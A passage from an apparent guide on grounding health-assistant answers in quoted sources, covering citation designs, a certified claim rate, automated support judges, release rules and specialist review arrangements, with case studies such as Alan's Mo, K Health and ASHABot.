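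The evidence on adding citations after drafting is conflicting. When Slobodkin and colleagues tried this, an automated check found support for only 50.2% of sentences, compared with 89.3% when the model selected source passages before writing. But Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend adding citations after drafting for high-stakes uses. Their human raters found every claim properly backed in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written alongside the text.

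The experiments used a small model, and some of the automated scores are hard to reconcile. On one dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness, which combines precision and recall, but only 27% for coverage. A correctness score of 94% requires recall of at least 89%, and the paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same way. The evidence for the recommendation is therefore weak. Searching for sources after writing is still useful for text that already exists, such as an archive of old answers or a plan that a dietitian wrote.

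**Showing approved passages unchanged.** Recski and colleagues built a tool that selects passages from the papers and displays them word for word. It can't invent a sentence, but it can select the wrong one or miss the right one. In a test with 20 queries and 100 pieces of text, the best selector scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary words. People also disagree about how much of a passage is relevant, so this score doesn't mean the selector missed half the evidence. A health operator can avoid part of the problem by storing short passages and always showing them whole.

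The result reads like a set of extracts, personalised only by the choice of passage, but a specialist can approve every word in advance, even when the answer is immediate. However, nobody has checked that the passage suits the person, so the woman with flu in the paracetamol example could receive an accurate line about eight tablets that is unsuitable for her.

| Design | Fluency | Delay | Personalisation | How it misses evidence | Where it fits |
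|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote while writing | Natural | One pass | Good | The quotation covers part of the claim | Chat answers from a capable model |
| Select quotations first | Natural | At least one extra step | Limited by what was selected | The selection overlooks a passage | Plans that a specialist will check |
| Write first, search afterwards | Natural | A second pass | Good | The search finds nothing, or a similar passage that gives no support | Existing text |
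| Show passages unchanged | Reads like extracts | Short | Choice of passage only | The selection fails, or the library has no suitable passage | Doses, warnings and emergency advice |

An operator can combine quotations within an explanation with source text shown unchanged. For example, a chat answer about a medicine could quote a source while explaining how the medicine works, then show the maximum dose and warnings exactly as they appear in the leaflet.

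### When a claim has no passage

The first step is to search the library again, because it may contain evidence the model didn't quote. Zhang and colleagues gave another model the partly supported claims, together with the sections the first model had read, and asked it to copy out the missing evidence. For each of the fourteen models, this produced a passage that passed the text match in at least 87% of cases. The team did not separately test whether these passages supported the claims, so the true recovery rate is probably lower.

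One example concerns low-dose aspirin in pregnancy. The answer recommended discussing 81 milligrams a day, from 12 weeks, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. It also left out the subject of its sentence, so a reader could not tell which women the guideline meant. A second search should look for both missing details. If it finds neither, the operator has three choices.

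The assistant can narrow a claim when a passage supports only part of it. Here it would drop the starting week, but it would still have to establish which women the advice covers. It can delete a claim, such as a remark about a medicine's popularity, when the rest of the answer is complete and safe without it.

When an unsourced claim affects safety, a specialist should decide whether to delete it. Suppose a draft permits a painkiller and warns against combining it with a blood thinner, and only the permission has a source. Deleting the warning would leave a fully sourced answer that is more dangerous than the draft. In a live chat with no specialist available, the assistant should withhold the permission too and send the user to a pharmacist.

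An unsourced claim can sound plausible. Chen and colleagues describe a model that answered a question about a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It wrote, without a citation, that a class of diabetes drugs had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. Another version of the model looked up the trial and found a reduction of 14%. The 38% figure was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. Both versions recommended the same treatment, so checking only the recommendation would have missed the error.

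### Calculations and advice from a user's own data

An AI system can produce the sentence "your protein target is 56 grams a day" by multiplying a guideline's rule (0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight) by the user's weight (70 kilograms), so no guideline contains that sentence. A citation can support the rule, but it can't establish the user's weight or show that the rule applies to her.

Searching for the finished number makes things worse, because it can match an unrelated figure by coincidence. US reference tables list 56 grams as the daily protein intake for adult men, and software could link that line to this woman's plan. The link would still look sound after her weight changed. It is safer to show the rule with its source, her weight with the date she gave it, and the calculation. Ordinary software should do the multiplication, because it gets the same result every time.

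Comparing a user's value with a threshold can be harder than it looks. Chen and colleagues had two physicians check a sample of claims that GPT-5.5 had judged. Many disagreements were over claims such as "eGFR 72 requires no dose adjustment", where the cited passage stated only that the drug was not recommended below 30. eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower is worse. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

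The stricter reading is better for an automated check. A drug unsuitable below 30 may still need a lower dose at 40, as metformin often does, and the passage doesn't rule out an adjustment at 72. If the source also states that no adjustment is needed above 30, the software only has to compare two numbers.

Comparing claims with source passages is not enough to check advice that weighs several facts about a person, such as which diet someone with both diabetes and kidney stones should try first. The assistant can cite the recommendation for each condition, but choosing between them is a judgement that a specialist should make.

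### A worked example with ibuprofen

An adult asks how to take 200 mg ibuprofen tablets for back pain. The assistant drafts three sentences:

> Adults can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, leaving at least four hours between doses. Do not take more than six tablets in 24 hours. Always take them with food, which prevents stomach ulcers.

The leaflet wording below is illustrative. It follows the usual form of UK leaflets for this medicine, but a working assistant would have to copy the current leaflet for the exact product. The dosing section begins with the heading "Adults and children over 12 years", and the software stores this heading with each line under it.

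| Claim | Leaflet wording | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adults can take one or two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets up to three times a day. | "Take 1 or 2 tablets with water, up to three times a day if needed." | Keep |
| Adults should leave at least four hours between doses. | "Leave at least 4 hours between doses." | Keep |
| Adults should not take more than six tablets in 24 hours. | "Do not take more than 6 tablets in 24 hours." | Keep |
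| Everyone should take the tablets with food. | "If you have a sensitive stomach, take the tablets with food." | Narrow to people with a sensitive stomach |
| Food prevents stomach ulcers from ibuprofen. | None | Delete |

If the model had copied the first line as "up to 3 times a day", the text match would have failed, because changing a word into a numeral is more than a formatting difference. The software would then have prompted the model for the quotation again. The first three claims also depend on the stored heading, because none of the quoted lines mentions adults, and on the leaflet's title, which gives the tablet's strength.

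The fourth claim is broader than its source, so the assistant adds the leaflet's condition. A second search finds no passage for the fifth, and the answer doesn't need it. The corrected version is:

> Adults can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, with at least four hours between doses. The maximum is six tablets in 24 hours. People with a sensitive stomach should take them with food.

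Deleting the fifth claim matters because it could have led someone with a stomach ulcer to think the tablets were safe with a meal. Ibuprofen leaflets say that people with a stomach ulcer should not take it. A checker following the draft's claims would not have found that warning, so the assistant should show it unchanged below the answer, with its own link.

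## Testing whether the cited passage supports the claim

In the ibuprofen example, anyone who reads the leaflet can see that a line about people with a sensitive stomach doesn't cover everyone. An assistant that answers thousands of questions a day needs software to make that comparison. The operator then has to find out how often the software is wrong, and decide what to do with an answer when only some of its claims pass.

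### Four tests and one overall rate

Each claim has to pass four tests:

1. The source exists and is still current.
2. The claim has a citation.
3. The quotation is exact, apart from small differences in formatting.
4. The quotation, read alone, fully supports the claim.

Only the test of support needs a person or another language model.

A reference can also be partly right when an assistant cites the open medical literature instead of a closed library. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* grades a reference 0 if nobody can verify it, 1 if the article exists but the citation has a wrong year, journal or other detail, and 2 if every detail matches the database record. It gives a separate point for relevance to the topic, a much looser standard than supporting a particular sentence.

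Invented references used to be the main worry. In *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (2023), 192 (31%) of the 610 references ChatGPT gave on kidney medicine were fabricated. A tool that searches before it answers can avoid most of these fabrications. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) put 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, a clinical assistant that uses retrieval, and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They note that they did not test whether the references supported the answers, and a busy doctor is unlikely to check about 33 citations per answer.

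Zhang and colleagues, whose system the previous section described, combine the tests in one figure, the certified claim rate:

> certified claim rate = claims with exact quotations that fully support them ÷ all claims

If a claim has several quotations, the software discards any that fail the text match, and the rest are judged together. The score's denominator includes claims without a citation, because otherwise a model could score 100% by citing only its safest claims.

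The certified claim rate is the share of claims with an exact quotation multiplied by the share of those claims that are fully supported. A model with 98% on one and 50% on the other has a certified claim rate of 49%. Splitting the rate this way shows the operator whether quotation or support needs work.

Many other studies use citation recall and citation precision. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines recall as the share of statements that their cited documents, taken together, fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. A statement with one citation that fully supports it and four irrelevant ones has 100% recall and 20% precision. Low precision wastes the time of anyone who checks the citations, but low recall is more dangerous because it means statements lack full support.

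### Two models through the tests

Zhang and colleagues used three American Heart Association guidelines, on heart disease prevention (2019), blood pressure (2025) and cholesterol (2026), and the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards of care. A model wrote 222 questions, three from each of 74 subsections. Of each three, one was factual, one was about a specific patient, and one was about how to discuss the subject with a patient. For example, one question was how to classify a blood pressure of 145/90 in a 62-year-old man with obesity and diabetes. Fourteen models answered every question using the same guideline sections.

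The table covers two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each percentage is a share of all the claims that model made.

| Claims that have | Claude Opus 5 (658 claims) | GPT-5.4 (536 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| A citation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| An exact quotation | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| At least partial support | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Full support (the certified claim rate) | 37.1% | 75.6% |
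| Full support after a second search | 85.1% | 92.7% |

All 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed the text match, so an operator that tested only for exact quotations would have rated the model very highly. The quotations supported at least part of nearly every claim, but they fully supported only 244 of the 658 claims.

Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections Claude Opus 5 had read, so the low figure doesn't mean that it made up the remaining claims. The second search described in the previous section found passages for 316 more claims, which brings the rate to 85.1%, though nobody separately tested whether those passages support the claims.

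The published counts also show what was wrong with Claude Opus 5's 98 remaining claims. In 54 of them, the model had overstated a point made in the quotation. Another 29 contained an addition for which the search found no passage, 13 had no exact quotation, and two had quotations that supported nothing in the claim. GPT-5.4 had 39 remaining claims, of which 24 were overstatements. Someone has to change an overstated claim, because adding more quotations can't fix it.

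Sentence length explains about a sixth of the gap between the two models. Just over half of the quoted claims from Claude Opus 5 ran to 35 words or more, compared with 29% of those from GPT-5.4. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long sentences as GPT-5.4, its support rate among quoted claims would have risen from 37.8% to about 44.5%. But GPT-5.4 also did better on sentences of similar length. Among quoted claims under 25 words, 81.0% of those from GPT-5.4 had full support, compared with 59.3% of those from Claude Opus 5.

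GPT-5 mini, a small model, had the best result, at 78.3%. Three other small models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7 Flash) failed at an earlier stage because they had no exact quotation for more than 40% of their claims. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest certified claim rate, at 13.2%.

The researchers repeated the whole test twice. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%. A difference of two or three points between models therefore means little, but the gap between these two is far too large to be due to chance.

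### How the quotations fell short

Zhang and colleagues sort the shortfalls into four types. The statin example below comes from a GLM-5.2 answer, and the other three only illustrate the definitions. The last column shows the total number of cases across all fourteen models.

| Type | Meaning of the quotation | What the claim does | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Two statins can lower cholesterol strongly and are preferred for high-risk patients | Adds the doses and a reduction of at least 50% | 2,725 |
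| Strength inflation | Doctors may consider a heart scan | Tells doctors that they should order one | 293 |
| Scope inflation | Adults with diabetes should take a medicine | Extends the advice to all adults | 115 |
| Causal upgrade | People who sleep badly have high blood pressure more often | Blames the high blood pressure on bad sleep | 12 |

Unsupported additions make up 87% of the total. Outright contradictions were very rare, at two of the 7,049 claims that had an exact quotation.

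The rare types of mismatch can do more harm than the common one. The doses in the statin claim may well be correct, and a longer quotation might be enough to support them. But advice that extends a medicine's use from people with diabetes to everyone is wrong, and more quotations would not fix it, so an operator should look at each type separately.

The system can also miss scope inflation, because a claim counts as this type only if the quotation itself states the narrower group. Suppose the line "Take 2 tablets" appears under the heading "Adults", and the assistant writes "Take two tablets" in reply to a question that doesn't mention age. A judge that sees only the quoted line will find full support, because the limit is in the heading. The operator can prevent this by giving the judge the stored heading with every quotation.

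### How far to trust an automated judge

DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotations supported the claims. It received only the question, the claim and the quotations. Its instructions allowed it to take a patient's details from the question but not to treat them as evidence. If it could not decide between two verdicts, it had to choose the one less favorable to the claim. It judged each claim three times, and the majority verdict counted.

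Two of the study's authors then labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 64 claims and the other on 62, and they agreed with each other on 64. Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judge's kappa was 0.86 with one author and 0.81 with the other, and the authors' kappa with each other was 0.85. On this sample, the judge agreed with the two authors about as often as they agreed with each other.

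For an operator, the direction of the errors matters more than the overall agreement, because a judge that is too strict causes extra work but one that is too lenient lets bad claims through. In every disagreement here, the judge was stricter than the person, and both authors accepted all 30 claims it had rated fully supported. This is encouraging, but with only 30 claims, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 10%.

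Two other models repeated the judging. GPT-5 mini gave similar results, but Grok 4.3 was much stricter. It lowered the support rate from 76.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.4's quoted claims and from 37.8% to 29.6% for Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 took the top two places with all three judges. Comparisons between models therefore seem fairly reliable, but a figure such as "at least 75% support" has no fixed meaning unless the operator names the judge.

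Earlier model judges were less reliable. Wang and colleagues compared eight models with doctors on whether cited documents fully supported a statement. The best model had a kappa of 0.62 and GPT-4o had 0.41, while the doctors' kappa with each other was 0.83. A model trained specially for medical inference had a kappa of 0.26. Wang and colleagues describe the agreement as good, which seems to overstate the best model's result and to be wrong for the other models.

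Some disagreements are about how much a reader can be expected to know. One example is the claim that cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19. To check it, the judge has to connect cardiac injury with raised levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A cardiologist can do this easily, but most patients can't. An assistant for the public should treat such a claim as unsupported until the assistant also cites a passage that explains troponin.

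### A stricter prompt, and what the design leaves open

When Zhang and colleagues asked for quotations that covered every point of a claim, the certified claim rate rose from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5. Part of Claude Opus 5's gain may be chance, since 37.1% was the lowest of its three runs. Measured from the model's average of 41.2%, the gain is about 13 points instead of 17.

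GPT-4.1 mini got worse, falling from 13.2% to 8.3%, because even fewer of its claims had an exact quotation. Any operator could easily try the change, but they would need to test it with the model they use.

Rates will probably be lower in practice. The library held an answer to every question, which won't be the case with real patients. The questions also imitate those of nurses and other care staff, who know the terms that guidelines use. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 such questions and found nearly all of them reasonable, but a reasonable question can still differ from what a worried patient would write.

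Counting each sentence as one claim also lowers the support rate for models that put many details in a sentence, because the whole sentence fails if one detail is missing from the cited passage. An operator that splits sentences into smaller claims will get a higher rate from the same text.

DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the guideline sections, decided which sentences were claims, and judged whether they were supported, and it was also one of the fourteen models. The researchers saw no sign that it favoured its own answers when they compared it with the other judges, but they could not rule out an effect from its role in the earlier steps.

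### Results from other systems

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known earlier result, which concerns citations to whole sources. Wu, Wu and colleagues built a program called SourceCheckup and used it to evaluate seven models on 800 medical questions, covering 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed these results.

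Those models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. They also can't be compared with the certified claim rate, because SourceCheckup tests a statement against a cited source, while Zhang and colleagues test it against a few quoted lines, which is a harder test to pass. Both studies found that a genuine source is often cited for more than it establishes.

In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) tested whether citations fail because the search fetched the wrong documents, using four models and 500 biomedical questions. The models read three or five research abstracts per question and cited them sentence by sentence, but only 27% to 41% of the citations supported their sentence. Giving the models up to 15 abstracts lowered the rate further. When the researchers supplied documents that experts had marked as correct, the answers improved but the citations hardly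 did. Claude Opus 5 also read evidence that it didn't quote. Together, these findings suggest that better retrieval alone won't fix citations.

The exact percentages in this study are uncertain because its judge was a small classifier that decides whether one text follows from another. The medical inference model in Wang and colleagues' comparison was a different program, but its poor result is a reason for caution.

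Wang and colleagues' own system, MedCite, has a model cite documents while it writes, then searches a database of medical papers again for each finished statement. With GPT-4o on one set of questions, adding this second search raised citation recall from 53.9% to 84.9%.

They also found that matching words worked better for this search than matching meaning. In a test with a smaller model, recall was 77.5% when searching by word and 65.9% when searching by meaning. For a statement about chlorotoxin, the search by meaning returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin. Drug names can be just as similar, so an operator should start its search for missing evidence with the exact name.

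### From single claims to whole answers

Rates per claim make a product look safer than it is, because users act on whole answers and one bad claim can be enough to cause harm. If each claim has a 90% chance of being fully supported, independently of the others, the chance that all the claims in a ten-claim answer are fully supported is about 35% (0.9^10).

If p is the share of claims that are supported and n is the number of claims in an answer, the share of fully supported answers is pⁿ. A short chat reply might contain three claims, and a week's meal plan could easily contain fifty.

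| Claims with support | Answers of 3 claims | Answers of 10 claims | Plans of 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

The formula gives a rough estimate of how many answers in the Johns Hopkins results would be fully supported. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer and 75.6% of its claims were supported, so about half of its answers would be fully supported. Claude Opus 5 made about three claims per answer, and around 5% of its answers would be fully supported.

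The assumption that claims fail independently often doesn't hold. If the search misses an important section, several claims in the same answer may lack evidence. With ten claims per answer and 90% of claims supported overall, the share of fully supported answers could range from zero, if every answer has one unsupported claim, to 90%, if all the unsupported claims are in one tenth of the answers.

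The results for GPT-4o with web search suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, about half of two-statement responses would be fully supported, but only 3% of ten-statement responses. Wu and colleagues found that slightly more than half of the responses were fully supported. Unless those responses were extremely short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. An operator can avoid assuming independence by counting fully supported responses directly, and should publish that figure next to the rate per claim.

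### Support, correctness and completeness

A cited passage can fully support a claim that is wrong. The German rheumatology chatbot wrongly answered that no JAK inhibitor was approved for a spinal disease, but this answer accurately repeated its guideline and would have passed every test in this section. Conversely, a claim from the model's training can be true even if the library contains nothing about it.

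Wang and colleagues measured whether answers were correct and whether the cited documents supported them. In one setup, GPT-4o answered a set of biomedical research questions from its training, and software added citations afterwards. Only 50.6% of the answers were correct, but the cited documents fully supported 75.9% of the statements in them. When the model read documents before answering, and a second search then completed the citations, accuracy rose to 75.6% and support to 84.5%. Because the database holds 24.6 million documents, a search can often find support for statements in a wrong answer.

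A small approved library makes this less likely, but someone still has to judge the source itself. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists what to assess: the study design, how current the source is, which population it covers, and the authority of the institution behind it. Most of that work should be done when documents are admitted to the library.

Completeness needs its own measure because an operator can raise the certified claim rate by deleting claims that lack full support. Deleting all such claims from Claude Opus 5's answers would raise the rate from 37.1% to 100%, but it would also remove 414 of the 658 claims, including some warnings. Refusals distort the rate similarly, because a refusal contains no claims and can't lower it.

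The simplest safeguard is for a specialist to list in advance the points that an answer on a given topic must contain. For ibuprofen, the list would include the maximum dose, stomach ulcers, pregnancy, and other painkillers of the same type. Software can check each answer for these points much as it checks claims, and the operator can report the share of required points present along with the share of questions the assistant declined.

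### Setting a release rule

An average over thousands of answers can't decide whether to release the one that a user is waiting for. The operator needs a rule for the single answer. A workable version could be:

- Release an answer automatically only if every claim passes all four tests and every required point is present.
- If a claim fails, let the software repair it once, by finding a better passage or narrowing the wording, and run all the tests again on the new text.
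- For doses, warnings and emergency advice, show the source text unchanged. A pass from the automated judge is not enough.
- If the answer still fails, send a plan to a specialist. In a live chat, withhold the advice that depends on the failed claim and refer the user to a pharmacist or doctor.

Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 answers with five claims each, and 90% of claims pass at the first attempt. If failures are independent, all five claims pass in 590 answers, which can be released immediately. Repairs raise the share of passing claims to 96% and the number of releasable answers to 815. The other 185 go to a specialist or end in a referral. An operator that can't have people read 185 of every 1,000 answers has to improve the drafts, most quickly by making answers shorter, with fewer claims. Lowering the standard would also reduce the number of answers left for review, but users would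 then receive the claims that failed.

Some of the 815 answers will contain an unsupported claim, because the judge makes mistakes. If 1% of the claims it passes are unsupported, about 5% of five-claim answers will contain at least one, or 40 of the 815. The residual error rate includes these as well as errors that no support test can find, such as an outdated guideline. Whether 40 is acceptable depends on the subject, because unsupported claims about fibre are a nuisance but ones about insulin could put someone in hospital.

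The operator has to measure that 1% by having specialists read a random sample of claims that the judge has passed. Overall agreement between the judge and the specialists doesn't measure it, because it mixes false passes with false alarms. If the specialists find no mistakes in the sample, three divided by the number of claims is roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence. With no mistakes in 30 claims, the rate could still be 10%, as in the Johns Hopkins sample. To show that the rate is below 1%, specialists have to read 300 passed claims without finding a mistake, and for 0.1% they have to read 3,000.

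Requiring two different judges to agree can reduce false passes without more reading. Grok 4.3 would have rejected many claims that DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted. The improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes, and it comes with a longer queue of rejected answers, many of them sound.

The operator also needs limits at which it stops automatic release. For example, it could have specialists read 100 released answers a week and stop if even one contradicts its source on a dose, or if more than a set number contain unsupported claims. It should set these limits before launch, when nobody has a reason to argue that a bad week was an exception.

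A new model, prompt, library or judge is a reason to repeat the test with the same questions. One run before the change and one after are too few, because the certified claim rate of Claude Opus 5 differed by six points between runs with the same setup.

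## Setting up specialist review

The release rule in the previous section sends an answer to a specialist when software can't repair it. The operator has to decide who that specialist is, which other texts need a human reader, and how long an approval lasts.

### Matching the reviewer to the content

A dietitian is the right reviewer for a week of menus, and a pharmacist for a dose, a drug interaction or advice about crushing a tablet. Advice on the cause of a symptom needs a physician's review, as does advice to stop or change a prescribed medicine. The best person to ask about changing a medicine is usually whoever prescribed it.

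A licence covers a whole profession, so it doesn't show that a reviewer is competent in a particular subject. A dietitian who works with children may never have planned meals for someone on dialysis. The operator should therefore keep a list of the subjects each reviewer can sign off, based on that person's recent practice. It should also make it easy for reviewers to hand a text to a colleague. Paying them a fee for each text they approve gives them a reason not to do so.

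Job titles are a poor guide to qualifications. In the United Kingdom, only people on the Health and Care Professions Council's register may call themselves dietitians, but anyone can use the title "nutritionist". The operator should look up each reviewer in the public register, record the registration number, where it is valid and any restrictions, and check again at every renewal.

Some texts need two reviewers. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks for a diet with more green vegetables. The vitamin K in them weakens the drug's effect, so a dietitian should check the menus, and a pharmacist or his doctor should check whether he needs extra blood tests. One reviewer has to sign off the whole plan, because otherwise each may assume the other has dealt with the interaction.

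The French health insurer Alan has a medical chat service that employed general practitioners (GPs) and specialists in fields such as nutrition, paediatrics and gynaecology. When Alan added an AI assistant called Mo in 2024, it limited Mo by type of reviewer, allowing it only in chats addressed to GPs (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, *Conversational Medical AI*, 2024).

Fully qualified reviewers aren't always available. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan, India. Its reviewers were nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training and no professional degree. To compensate, the team required at least three of them to agree on an answer and doctors to approve anything added to the chatbot's library.

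### Four ways to arrange the review

| Arrangement | What the specialist reads | What it misses | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every text before release | Each finished text, with the user's data | Errors the reviewer overlooks, and facts nobody asked the user for | Plans for delivery later |
| Approve a library once and reuse it unchanged | Each standard text, once per version | Whether the text suits this user, and questions the library doesn't cover | Common questions, doses and warnings |
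| Review only flagged texts | Texts that a rule or program marks as risky | Every error in a text without a flag | Large services with reliable data about users |
| Sample after release | A small share of texts that users already have | Nearly every individual error | Measuring quality, alongside another arrangement |

Approving a library works only if the software shows the approved text unchanged. If a model rewords the text, the specialist has approved the source but not the answer, as with ASHABot, where GPT-4 wrote each answer from the doctors' library. Approved documents can also disagree. In a pilot with 374 questions, ASHABot gave nine inaccurate answers, and Ramjee and colleagues traced three of them to discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses.

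Having specialists review a sample of answers after release is quality control. If the sample reveals that 2% of answers contain a wrong dose, the operator can fix the cause, but the people who received those answers may already have taken the dose. An operator that only reviews samples can't truthfully tell users that a specialist has reviewed the answer in front of them.

### Mo and the fifteen minutes

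Doctors checked Mo's messages after Mo sent them, although descriptions of Mo can give the impression that a doctor approved each one before the patient saw it. Alan's *Is AI ready for patients?* (November 2024) states that a doctor verified every message within 15 minutes. Those 15 minutes began when Mo sent the message. In the three-week trial that Lizée and colleagues report, patients in the Mo group took a median of 1.1 minutes to reply, so most had read and answered the message long before the doctor's deadline.

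The doctors could stop Mo at any point, and they had to take over the chat if they hid a message. They also had to read the complete conversation at the end and check in with the patient. Of Mo's 1,265 messages, they rated 45 as poor and hid three. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of the 298 completed conversations but rated none dangerous overall. Alan's own doctors were judging Alan's product, so an outside panel might have been stricter.

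According to Alan's terms of use, *Mo Beta Program* (13 March 2026), a separate AI system now checks each answer after Mo produces it and decides whether a clinician needs to review it. Clinicians aim to review flagged answers within 15 minutes between 7 am and midnight, and within three hours overnight. Alan also selects about 0.5% of answers at random for review.

The change is probably due to scale, though the terms don't include a reason. In the 2024 trial, Mo sent about 60 messages a day, and Alan's chat team had 18 doctors. By spring 2026, Alan was rolling Mo out to the 800,000 people it covers, according to Boursorama's *Les IA compagnons de santé sortent de l’ombre, avec prudence*.

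Reading a 0.5% random sample gives much less protection than reading everything. It would have picked about six of the 1,265 messages from 2024, with roughly a 1.5% chance of including any of the three that doctors hid. Almost all the protection now depends on the flagging system, and the terms don't state how many unsafe answers it misses. Alan could estimate that number from the unflagged answers in its random sample, but the sample would need to be large.

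### K Health and the doctor's screen

K Health, an American company, built software for clinics. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues studied it at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic, in the summer of 2024 (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, 2025). The software asked each patient about 25 questions in five minutes and read the medical record. It then suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals to a physician, who saw the patient by video and decided what to do.

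Physicians had to scroll down to see the software's suggestions, and nobody knows how often they did. A service like this can truthfully claim that a doctor made every decision, but not that a doctor checked the suggestions.

Experts rated the software's suggestions as optimal in 77.1% of the 461 visits and the physicians' final decisions as optimal in 67.1%. The true gap may be smaller, because K Health funded the study, its employees took part in the rating, and the raters knew which decisions came from the software. The physicians were better at adapting to new information during the visit. A reviewer who only reads a draft doesn't get that information, which is a good reason to let reviewers contact the user.

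K Health still offers this kind of preparation. In May 2026, it announced that its software would question patients at Penn Medicine's virtual urgent care service and draft a chart for the clinician before the consultation.

Its newer product, PatientGPT, answers patients' questions before they see a clinician. Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026) say the chatbot responds in real time using the patient's own medical record, and clinicians can review summaries of the chats. Licensed providers oversee the first, limited version. According to a statement in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), the chatbot passes patients to clinicians when ambiguity or risk persists. HIT Consultant (2026) reports a similar handover at Novant Health for urgent cases. Because patients get answers immediately, their protection depends on how well the software identifies those it should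 hand over.

### What should always go to a specialist

If ASHABot's model found no answer in its library, it replied "I don't know", and the software forwarded the question to the nurse-midwives. Every other answer went straight to the health worker. An earlier version of the software, for cataract patients, had sent every answer to an expert. Ramjee and colleagues narrowed the review because the nurse-midwives were already overstretched.

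A model can also be wrong when it does find an answer. All nine inaccurate answers in the pilot would have bypassed the nurse-midwives. During the main deployment, a health worker accidentally swapped the vaccines for two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months. ASHABot answered that she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she stopped worrying. The advice may have been right, but a clinician should review a vaccine error in two infants, and the chatbot had no rule for referring it to one.

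Facts about the user are better triggers than the model's own doubt. At a minimum, these should make review mandatory:

| Trigger | How ordinary advice can cause harm | Suitable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy or breastfeeding | Common painkillers such as ibuprofen can harm the baby in later pregnancy | Physician, midwife or pharmacist; a dietitian for meals |
| A user under 18 | Doses depend on age and weight, and a strict diet can slow growth | Paediatrician, or a pharmacist or dietitian who works with children |
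| Kidney disease | Healthy foods such as beans and bananas can raise potassium too far | Dietitian who works with kidney patients |
| A current or past eating disorder | A calorie target can make the illness worse | Dietitian and mental health clinician with experience of eating disorders |
| Starting, stopping or changing a medicine | Cutting carbohydrates on an unchanged insulin dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar | The prescriber, or a pharmacist working with the prescriber |

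The operator can add triggers for its own users, such as cancer treatment, recent surgery or a severe allergy. The assistant has to ask about every trigger before it drafts anything, and "not sure" should count as yes. People also reveal triggers outside the form. A woman who leaves the pregnancy question blank may later ask which cheeses she can eat "now that I'm expecting", so software should check the chat as well.

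Uncertainty is still useful as an additional trigger for review. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, the chance that the patient needed emergency care was neither clearly high nor clearly low in 133 of 639 visits with complete records (about a fifth). In those visits, the software withheld its usual suggestions and only prompted the physician to consider an emergency referral, which kept a weak guess from influencing the physician.

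Some messages shouldn't enter a review queue. Somebody with chest pain, for example, needs the emergency number immediately. In 2024, Alan switched Mo off in psychological emergencies and left those chats to its human staff.

### What the reviewer sees and decides

Reviewers need everything on one screen, or they will skip the parts that take effort to find. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, placed the patient's conversation, a structured note and the draft message side by side. For a health assistant with approved sources, the screen should contain:

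- the user's data, with the date of each item and any questions the user skipped
- the exact draft that the user will receive
- each claim beside its passage, with the passage's heading and the date of the source
- the checks that failed, including those the software has since repaired
- the trigger that sent the text for review

The reviewer's screen should show failures that the software has repaired, because a repair can be wrong. For example, if the software narrowed a claim from "everyone" to "adults", the reviewer should know that the passage may not apply to a 17-year-old user.

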